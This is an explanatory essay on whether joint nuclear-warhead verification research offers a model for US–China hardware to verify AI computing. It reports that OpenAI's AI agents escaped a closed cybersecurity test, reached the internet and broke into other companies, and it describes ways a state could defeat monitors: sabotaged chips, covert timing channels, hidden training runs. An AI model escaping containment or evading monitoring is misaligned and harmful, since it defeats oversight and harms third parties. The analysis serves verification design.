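# Joint nuclear verification research as a model for developing AI verification hardware with rivals

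## What joint verification research is, and why people working on AI agreements look to it

In joint verification research, two or more states design and test equipment and procedures that one of them would use to check whether another is keeping an agreement. Most of this research concerns nuclear weapons. Since 2007 the United Kingdom, which has them, and Norway, which has promised never to acquire them, have looked for ways to confirm that a state is dismantling its warheads. About thirty countries have since joined a larger partnership with the same aim. Some researchers now propose that the United States and China develop equipment for checking agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Britain and Norway are allies, while the United States and China are rivals.

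Suppose a state says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. Its treaty partner would like to look inside, but the contents are secret, so the partner has to rely on an instrument. An instrument supplied by the warhead's owner might show "pass" whatever the container held, while one supplied by the partner might record the secrets for the partner to recover later. People working on AI agreements look to this research because they face much the same problem in checking a data centre without exposing a company's most valuable AI model.

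### Terms

The host is the party whose site, warhead or data centre is checked, and the inspector is the party that checks it. In a December 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Britain was the host and Norway was the inspector. Papers on AI often call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures for measuring a secret object and releasing only an agreed, unclassified answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by the two governments for a treaty conference, describes the one they built. Their device measures the gamma rays that plutonium gives off and shows only whether the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, is above an agreed threshold. It does not reveal the exact composition, which a host may regard as sensitive.

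Managed access is the planning and procedures a host uses to let inspectors into a sensitive site without revealing its secrets. In the 2010 exercise, for instance, the hosts set up increasingly strict checkpoints and withheld the building's plans.

Authentication is how the inspector makes sure that equipment measures correctly and that nobody has altered it. For example, the inspector might compare the program inside a detector with the code both sides agreed on. Certification is how the host makes sure that the same equipment is safe on its site and leaks no secrets. The host's engineers might open the detector to look for a hidden transmitter or to check that it cannot cause a spark near explosives.

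These two checks interfere with each other. Once the host's engineers have been alone with the detector, the inspector cannot be sure that they left it unaltered, and the host has the same worry once the inspector has been alone with it. Norway and the United Kingdom found that it takes a great deal of time to authenticate equipment to both parties' satisfaction and then monitor it so that the result still holds. They came to favour joint design, in which both parties agree on a device's specification, hardware, software and tests from the start.

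### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All its other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and may not in any way assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek or accept help in making them.

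Either country could therefore break the ban on nuclear weapons assistance during a British–Norwegian inspection. A British engineer who told a Norwegian colleague how much plutonium a warhead contains, or in what shape, could be giving forbidden assistance, and the colleague who asked could be seeking it, however friendly the two countries are. That is why, as Norway and the United Kingdom put it, inspectors cannot have unrestricted access to warheads. The ban also restricts design work, because people building a warhead detector together cannot discuss what is in the warhead. The two governments worked around this by inventing a nuclear-armed country called "Torland", a country without nuclear weapons called "Luvania" and a treaty between them. They held the 2010 exercise in a part of the British site that has no role in real dismantlement, and in the early years they tested their detector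 on substitutes for plutonium. They say they never discussed or used any information that could help a state develop nuclear weapons.

The treaty both motivates and limits the research. Article VI commits every member, with or without nuclear weapons, to pursue effective measures towards disarmament, and the two governments present their work as contributing to that effort.

AI has no counterpart to Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Developers guard their models because the models are worth a lot of money and because a rival state might steal them. Those are strong reasons, but a government can weigh them against the benefits of an agreement, which it can't do with a treaty prohibition.

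### The organisations

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to do this kind of research together. The Norwegian participants came from several laboratories, including the country's defence research establishment, its radiation protection authority and the Institute for Energy Technology. The British participants came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs, builds and maintains Britain's warheads.

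The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) is much larger. The US State Department announced it in December 2014 and leads it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington. NTI counted 30 partner countries at the partnership's tenth anniversary. The partners include states with and without nuclear weapons, and their work ranges from paper studies to practical exercises.

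The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that non-nuclear-weapon states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its instruments are in everyday use, unlike the British–Norwegian detector, which its makers call a research tool. From 1996 to 2002, the agency also worked with the United States and Russia on ways to inspect material from weapons while its form was still classified. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, develops and tests measuring instruments and seals for the IAEA and for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate.

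### What AI verification hardware would check

AI verification hardware lets one party check a claim about another's AI computing. This computing happens in data centres with thousands of specialised chips, and its two main kinds are training and inference. In training, a model learns by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Satellites and spies can show a rival the outline of a data centre and its power supply, but they cannot be relied on to reveal the computations inside, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

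*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that such devices might test: that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training, that the model running on them is the one that passed certain safety tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo builds this hardware, so it has an interest in the demand for it. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds rules that the US and China might want. Developers would report models during training, get approval before any use, including in-house use, and keep them from being used for banned purposes such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing forbidden work, since checking which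 model is running would not reveal it.

Much of the inspector's task is the same whatever the rule. The inspector has to establish which models, data and code the host actually used, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. This working paper from the research organisation RAND lists six possible sources of assurance. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

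A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, here the cables between AI chips. On its own it is the opposite of an information barrier, because the copy is full of the host's secrets. The proposals therefore surround it with further steps:

1. The host keeps the copied data. The inspector receives only a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data that fixes what they were without disclosing them.
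2. The inspector later picks some of the records at random, and the host has to produce the originals in a secure facility. If the host has changed anything, the originals no longer match the commitment.
3. Computers in that facility run the sampled computation again, which is known as re-execution, and compare the outcome with the record.
4. Only an agreed answer leaves the facility, for example that the declared model did or did not produce the recorded output.

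Together, these steps do for a data centre what the British–Norwegian detector is meant to do for a lump of plutonium. But they don't cover data centres that the host has hidden. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem. The IAEA's older inspection system faced a version of it, concentrating on the facilities that states declared and repeatedly missing secret ones.

Most of this equipment is at an early stage. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They added that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until research had advanced considerably. A year later Amodo was assembling a pilot system, with taps and re-execution, on a single rack of Nvidia chips.

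### Why interest rose in 2026

A small research field had worked on these questions since about 2020, and it gained a much larger audience in July 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach had rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress. Altman said afterwards that the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

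A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 by August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories write that the leading developers believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

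The letter's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted only the option of a pause. The letter does not mention inspectors, hardware or China, but other people made that connection. Nolan reported that no company can credibly slow down by itself, so the labs want someone who can confirm that all of them are slowing down at once. Some experts, Nolan added, had in mind a deal like those used in nuclear arms control. The think tank IFP recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In November Chinese and Western researchers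 discussed "mutually trusted R&D" on verification in a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

### How far the comparison goes

States have had the most practice at checking on each other in nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over fifty years of international verification and more than a dozen agreements that required it. The similarities Baker finds between nuclear arms control and AI include well-resourced adversaries, secrets to protect, and large national stocks of items with both civilian and military uses. The record is also encouraging, because the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure in any of the three groups of treaties Baker examined, which were treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or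 Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests.

However, that success came mostly from simpler methods than AI verification would need. Inspectors under the arsenal treaties mainly made basic measurements to confirm what the other side had declared. None of those systems depended on jointly designed electronics that examine a secret object and report only a conclusion. The precedents for such electronics are the research partnerships, which have a shorter history and whose equipment has rarely been used outside the laboratory.

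The partners in that research, Britain and Norway, also had little reason to fear each other. Both are founding members of NATO, and the suspicion in their exercises was scripted. Aware of this issue, the two governments distinguish trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence, and they argue that verification must produce high confidence however little trust there is. But two friendly governments cannot easily find out whether their methods would produce that confidence between enemies. The roles would differ too. Only Britain had warheads to hide, whereas the United States and China would each be both host and inspector, with secrets to guard and an opportunity to steal the other's. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even talks about AI safety between those two are vulnerable to worries about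 intent and access.

Opinions differ on what to do about this. Harack and colleagues think rivals could inspect each other's verification equipment or manufacture it together, and could run the most sensitive tests in a neutral data centre they both helped build. Cankaya argues in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics both sides can trust, without success. Cankaya proposes instead that each side rely on its own chips and that the two sets check each other. Others think the main obstacle is political. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless Washington first applies heavy pressure through export controls.

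## The case for designing the equipment together

Supporters of joint design think that the United States and China would rely on a verification device only if both had helped make it. A network tap in a Chinese data centre would raise the same suspicions as a warhead detector. A tap supplied by China might skip the traffic from a forbidden training run, and one supplied by the United States might secretly send out parts of a Chinese model, perhaps by encoding a few bits at a time in the timing of its routine reports. Either government could refuse the other's device without evidence of cheating, simply because cheating would be possible and hard to notice.

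Letting the suspicious side take the device apart does not work for advanced electronics, according to Harack and colleagues, whose July 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the case in most detail. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. An engineer can scan each layer under a microscope, but has to strip it off to reach the next. The resulting images reveal little about other chips, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Random sampling might catch a cheat who had to alter many chips, but it would probably miss one who needed only a single altered chip to get inside a secure system.

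The inspector could watch the chips being made instead, but manufacturers would resist. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owe their lead partly to trade secrets that an observer might learn. Their governments would treat the loss of those secrets as an economic threat and perhaps a military one.

Rivals could use simple chips made with older manufacturing methods. These chips have fewer and larger transistors, and engineers can reliably image the simplest of them after they are made. Rivals could also make them together in an older factory without exposing anyone's best technology. Such chips are slower, so a chip that both sides can check has to be given a task that needs little computing power.

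Software raises the same problem. Even if both sides have read a program, they cannot trust its results if one side has secretly altered the processor it runs on, so they have to check the hardware first and work up to the software. Supporters conclude that the two sides should decide together what the device must do, which parts it uses, what code it runs and how to test it. Norway and the United Kingdom came to prefer a similar approach after several years of practical work.

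### The Oxford proposal

Harack and colleagues propose leaving the AI chips as they are and doing the checking with separate, narrow-purpose devices on the network. AI chips work in groups of dozens to hundreds, called pods. The chips inside a pod exchange too much data to record, so the devices would sit at the pod's edge and cover only the data that enters and leaves. Each device would send the inspector a stream of cryptographic commitments. They estimate that engineers might design, build and install the devices in as little as several months. Adding new features inside the AI chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then gradually replace those already in use.

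The devices are useless if data can bypass them. Both sides would therefore first inspect the data centre to confirm that it holds the declared equipment, wired as declared, and nothing else that could transmit. Cameras and acoustic sensors would then monitor for tampering. Inspectors would return at random times, when they wanted to challenge something, or when the host needed to replace hardware. AI chips break down often, and nobody yet knows how much having an inspector present at every repair would slow a data centre.

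The inspector's tests would run in the neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build. The centre would probably be in a third country, and both sides would monitor it constantly. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed, and either could wipe or destroy the machines' memory if it feared a raid. The host would bring its records, and the inspector would bring its tests. The inspector also has secrets to protect, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them. Both sides would read the code that runs the tests, while the host's data and the most sensitive test content stayed hidden.

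If software could not settle a case, a human assessor inside the building might look at the data and send out a single yes or no. One suggestion is to signal the answer with a flag that both sides can see from far outside. The assessor might then be barred for several years from working for any government or major AI company.

Rivals could also move some of their ordinary AI computing into neutral data centres. A country that left the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had placed there, which would give it a reason to stay.

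A less demanding version of this private testing already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. Such demonstrations rely on techniques like confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides data even from the machine's operator and lets an outsider confirm which program ran. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, and Harack would not rely on it against one.

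The neutral data centre is the least certain part of the plan. Harack and colleagues call it a "major crux" and know of no public solution to the security problems it would face. Rerunning a large model's computations also takes powerful chips, which nobody can inspect, and the simple network devices were meant to avoid that difficulty. Cutting the building off from outside networks might keep a sabotaged chip from leaking secrets, but the chip could still produce false results. Isolation also makes it harder for either government to monitor the building remotely.

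The scheme also cannot by itself check computing that uses outside tools such as the internet, as AI agents now routinely do.

The report estimates that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. It recommends starting before there is a treaty to verify. It cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors needed equipment to confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet plant were permitted, and work on such equipment had begun years before the signing. This is good evidence for starting early but weaker evidence for joint design, since the inspectors did not depend on jointly designed information barriers.

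### Developing in private or in public

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to develop the parts that both sides must trust. In the collaborative approach, engineers from the rival states build and test a device together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. Each side can follow every decision and insist on a different component or another test. But its engineers must work closely with people who may be looking for secrets or for a chance to plant a flaw. The project also stops if either government withdraws its permission. Even if both teams are honest and as capable as those of the United States and China, they can still overlook something.

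The alternative is to publish the designs and code so that other governments, companies and independent researchers can look for flaws too. Sponsors would pay substantial bounties for the flaws they found. The report suggests paying only for flaws that nobody has yet reported, which rewards speed, and raising the payment as the design matures. According to the report, this could produce more hostile testing than even a great power could easily match. Open development also lets researchers begin before the United States and China have agreed on anything.

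In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) favour an open design for a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). A secure processor would monitor the information going to and from an AI chip and block any computation that broke the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable the chip. Governments would have good reason to fear equipment that could switch off their computing on a rival's orders, so Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would publish the whole design and require a quorum of the parties to approve any change to the rules.

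Open development has two weaknesses. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may gain more by keeping it secret than by claiming the bounty. A published design also does not prove that the device in the data centre matches it. Harack and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a factory with its own secrets could make a chip from an open design in a way that lets everyone confirm that nobody had changed it. Open development could replace much of the joint design work, but the two sides would still have to make the devices together or inspect them afterwards.

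### Which research rivals can safely share

Working with a rival could do harm even if the resulting device were sound. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four harms. The research might advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opportunity for sabotage. They assessed four areas of research for these risks and concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting AI incidents, are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluations.

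Verification research carries relatively little risk, mainly because it tests claims a developer has already made. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used, for instance, is unlikely to help anyone build a better model. Evaluation research carries more risk because it often looks for ways to get a model to perform as well as possible. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster meant for safety research, is risky because a partner can put it to other uses.

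Partners in verification can also limit in advance what their equipment can detect. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Simple hardware is also easier to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

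Two of the four risks are still serious in verification research. One is that it could expose sensitive information. Designing a device to monitor AI chips could require deep knowledge of the other side's hardware, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems. Devices that work with any chip would reduce this exposure, which favours the separate network devices in the Oxford proposal. The other risk is a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that would let the partner who planted it appear to comply while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues recommend open development with large bounties to address this risk.

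The paper supports joint hardware less strongly than its overall ranking suggests. The rankings are the authors' judgements, and the paper does not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. Its safest examples are methods for confirming facts that both sides already know, whereas it identifies hardware as a particular danger to secrets. Five people, including Harack and Bucknall, worked on both this paper and the Oxford report, so the two are not independent.

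### Talking to China but building at home

In its 2026 plan for preparing verification with China, the think tank IFP proposes an American consortium to turn early ideas into working equipment, but not a device developed jointly with China. Industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the consortium. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Access to hardware is also a constraint, because a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million. The consortium would provide equipment for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

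One of the competitions would imitate an agreement between rivals. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and accept mock rules, such as being allowed to run models but not train them. Teams could win prizes by breaking the rules undetected or by proving that another team had broken them. National AI institutes could enter teams. This would add some of the hostile testing that joint design is supposed to provide, although IFP doubts that any contest could match what a powerful state would try under a real agreement.

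China's part is mostly discussion. In their AI dialogue, the two governments would consider which verification technologies to use, and whether to check each other directly or rely on a third party. These talks are meant to inform their "respective domestic development", so each country would still build its own equipment. IFP separately recommends that the international network of AI institutes work with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's, to harmonise verification techniques. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

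In a footnote, IFP acknowledges that American government involvement might make other countries trust the technology less. It says those governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but it considers speed more important. This should worry supporters of joint design, because Chinese engineers could not clear a finished American device by inspection. Putting speed first makes more sense for prototypes. American engineers could find out at home which designs work, then start again with Chinese colleagues on a version simple enough to build together. Starting again becomes harder once companies have installed the American version and grown used to it.

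### What supporters still have to show

The case for joint design depends first on whether a device can be simple enough for both sides to check and still fast enough to be useful. Harack and colleagues do not know whether both sides could trust existing high-speed network equipment. If not, engineers would have to use slower parts that both sides could check, and arrange them so that they did not slow down the data centre.

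Confidence in the device also has to last. Two teams may agree that a device is sound when they finish it, but it will then spend years in a building that one of them controls, among equipment that needs constant repair. Supporters have to show that seals, sensors and repeat inspections can keep that confidence justified against a state with plenty of time and money to defeat them. The neutral data centre has to meet an even higher standard because it would hold both sides' secrets.

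Finally, joint design has to be better than the alternatives, and Harack and colleagues suggest one. If no single device can satisfy both sides, the host and the inspector could each install their own on the same connection. Both would compute commitments from the same traffic, but only the host's would keep a copy of the data. A third device from a neutral party could help when the two disagreed. The rivals would still have to agree on what the devices should compute, but neither would have to rely solely on electronics that the other had helped make.

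## The case for each side trusting only its own electronics

Harack and colleagues treat letting each side install its own device as a fallback, but Naci Cankaya would make it the main plan. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states could both trust. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones without computing power, such as glass fibre, which is why the scheme is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter". The paper is still a draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

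### Why give up on shared chips

Supporters of joint design hope that two governments can at least inspect simple chips, but Cankaya doubts that inspection would show whether a chip had been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. One reader of the draft replied that statistical tests on the chip's output would expose this attack, but passing a test for one known attack does not rule out others.

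Network taps also contain more electronics than their simple job suggests. A tap's receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn flashes of light into bits, and a government can spend years securing such parts just for its own use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Harack co-wrote that survey, and the Oxford group behind the joint-design proposal also published the Cankaya paper, so the two camps overlap.

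Confidential computing does not solve the problem either. Anyone relying on a chip's own proof of which program ran has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer (*AViD Workshop 2026*), so a Chinese inspector checking an Nvidia chip would have to trust Nvidia.

Cankaya makes the task easier by assuming that a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Such a government has reason to comply if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the damage it would suffer, exceeds what it expects to gain. The equipment then only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, not block every violation, and random checks can do that cheaply.

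### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a data centre is answering customers' questions with an AI model. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure data can enter and leave only through known cables. An optical splitter on each cable copies the traffic. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light continues down each. It has no electronics that anyone could reprogram.

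The copy goes to the inspector's own computer, the tap, which turns it into hashes that serve as the cryptographic commitments. A hash is a fixed-length value that a public formula computes from any amount of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data, or find other data with the same hash.

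Cankaya wants the tap to be as crude as possible, with a fixed circuit instead of software. It would cut the traffic into slices without detecting where one answer ends and the next begins. The host would keep the original data and an index of what each slice contains. A false index would not help the host much, because the inspector can later check it against the original data.

The tap receives some of the host's most valuable secrets, so the host has to make sure that only hashes come out. A second splitter gives the host a copy of every outgoing message. The host computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match those in the message. The tap could still hide information in the colour or timing of its light pulses. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts each message into an electrical signal and resends it as new light pulses on the host's own schedule.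 The inspector then needs to check that the host didn't alter the message on the way, so another splitter returns a copy to the tap for comparison.

Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and sends its choices in through a one-way link. The matching originals go into a sealed room whose only data connections are monitored fibres. This room is inside the host's building, unlike the Oxford proposal's neutral data centre. Cankaya would put at least three small groups of computers in the room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The groups would use different hardware and software, so that one flaw was less likely to affect them all. Together they might fill as few as three server racks.

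Each group reruns the sampled work, which takes powerful AI chips. Nobody can fully inspect such chips, so each side would pair them with a small, simple computer of its own. The simple computer gives the AI chip the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer, then compares that answer with the chip's. This would make it hard for a sabotaged chip to fake a match, unless the host had managed to hide the recorded answer among the inputs.

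The comparison works best if the answers match exactly. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya's paper *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can simulate this rounding exactly. The host has to record details such as its software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The demonstration used a small open model with about four billion parameters.

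The computers then determine whether the work was allowed. Checking that the model is on an approved list is straightforward, but judging what someone used it for may take another AI model that reads the exchange. If all three groups of computers agree, they send their verdict out through the same kind of double-checked link as the hashes. When they find nothing wrong, the message might contain only the hashes they examined. If they disagree, nothing is sent and an investigation begins. The inspector could still leak a single bit by making its computers disagree, so the two sides need to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

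### What a clean run of checks proves

The inspector can re-execute only a tiny part of the work. Suppose that a share p of all the records breaks the rules and that the inspector picks n records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest share that could plausibly escape, set this probability to 5%:

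(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If 300 checks find no failures, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the records break the rules. If 10,000 checks find none, the limit is 0.03%. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true share were at or above the limit, the checks would find no failures at most one time in twenty.

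The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day, and 10,000 checks would cover about one request in 1.7 million. But the limit is a percentage, and 0.03% of 17 billion is still about five million requests a day. Whether that matters depends on what those requests are for, and Cankaya lists how much cheating would be consequential as an open question.

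Repeating the checks makes sustained cheating much harder. A host that broke the rules in only 0.01% of its records would have a 37% chance of going undetected through one day of 10,000 checks, and a less than 0.1% chance through a week.

These figures hold only if the records are complete and the host commits to them before it can know which ones the inspector will pick. The calculation also counts every record equally, although one might involve far more computing or harm than another.

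The calculation also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If a check recognises only half of them, the probability of a clean result on each pick rises to 1 − p/2, and after 300 clean checks the upper bound on the share of violations is about 2%. Exact re-execution might come close to recognising every violation when the question is which model ran. That level of reliability is much less plausible when an AI model has to judge whether a conversation was part of a banned influence campaign, especially since the conversation might contain text written to mislead the model.

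False alarms could be a worse problem. If the computers wrongly flagged one innocent record in a thousand, 10,000 checks a day would produce about ten false alarms, and a day without any would be very rare. A reader of the draft argued that a host could then hide real cheating among the false alarms until the inspector learned to ignore them. Cankaya recognises this problem and wants the two governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm, but the draft does not describe the procedure. This is a serious gap because false alarms are most likely in judging how an approved model was used, which Cankaya considers the hardest task.

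### What both sides would still have to share

Cankaya claims that no digital part of the scheme needs the trust of both sides, but both would still have to trust the splitters, one-way links and enclosures they share. The enclosures stop data from bypassing the splitters and links. All of this equipment is far easier to check than a processor. An engineer can examine a splitter under a microscope, and if a proper inspection would destroy it, either side can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

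The sealed room is harder to secure, partly because power lines can carry hidden signals and Cankaya does not yet know how to supply the room with electricity securely. It is also unclear who should provide the device that feeds data to the splitter, which copies them to the three groups of computers, since all three groups would depend on that device. The room also needs much stricter secrecy than the rest of the building. Elsewhere, a host could hardly run a secret AI service through a leak of a few bits per second. But the inspector's computers in the room work directly on the host's model and customer data, so even a few leaked bits might matter.

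*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The host could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could repeat it inside one that the host controls. Both sides have to accept the enclosure in either case.

They also have to agree on many technical details:

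- how much traffic goes into each hash
- how many chips sit inside each monitored boundary
- how the inspector draws its samples
- what exactly a verdict may contain.

Small choices among these could favour one side. A verdict with a few more digits than it needs could be used to leak secrets. One reader of the draft warned that if the host could influence the sampling or the way the tap groups traffic, it might arrange for violations to go undetected.

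The tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues shows how much of the design the two sides have to share. Some fields in internet traffic have to be random, and whoever chooses their values could use them to send a hidden message. To prevent this, each side's machine commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the tap uses a combination of the two. The sides can build these machines separately, but both machines have to follow the same procedure. If the procedure has a flaw, both machines will have it, even if their chips are made in different countries.

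The two sides would therefore still need some joint development. Cankaya's scheme would remove most of the shared hardware and much of the shared software, but they would still have to agree on the specification and the tests. That leaves much less to do together, and engineers can write and attack a specification without learning how the other side makes its chips. Outsiders can also help. Eventually, though, the two sides would have to connect their machines and test whether they kept producing identical results. People working on such equipment seem aware of this. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, participants at a workshop on it discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers.

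A zero-knowledge proof could shrink the shared part further, and Cankaya keeps it as a second plan. The host would use this mathematical method to prove that a stated computation produced a certain output without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. The inspector would no longer need computers in a sealed room. The method is slow. One tested system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the host would have to prove only a sample, and Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could supply about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to 0.028%. A model a hundred times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same result, or 0.5% of the fleet in the example. These numbers make the amount of computation look manageable, although *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still treats it as the main problem, and nobody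 has yet worked out how to include the exact simulation of rounding in such a proof.

### Training runs and hidden computing

The scheme suits inference much better than training. For inference, the monitored boundary can surround a few hundred chips, and the traffic crossing it is mostly questions and answers. In a large training run, chips across the data centre constantly exchange updates to the model, so the boundary would have to surround the whole cluster or the taps would have to handle far more data. Training is also harder to re-execute, because each step starts from the model that the previous steps produced. The inspector can repeat a single answer without repeating the others, but to repeat a stretch of training it needs a copy of the model saved at the start of that stretch and enough hardware to continue from there.

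Researchers have only partial solutions for verifying training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeats selected intervals of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, but the auditor sees the model's internal state, which a rival government would not accept. *OVIG* (2026) finds that exact replay is difficult to use in training systems built for speed. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, write that no technical method for verifying training exists, and propose one based on zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya would begin by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. That might be enough for an agreement about how companies use their models, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement to slow AI development, which would have to limit training.

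A host might also secretly train a model inside the monitored boundary. The taps are meant to stop the results from leaving, and they do not directly prevent the training. If re-execution is slightly inexact, the host can hide information in the small differences that remain unexplained. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-execution would prevent most of this leakage, which is why the rounding problem matters so much.

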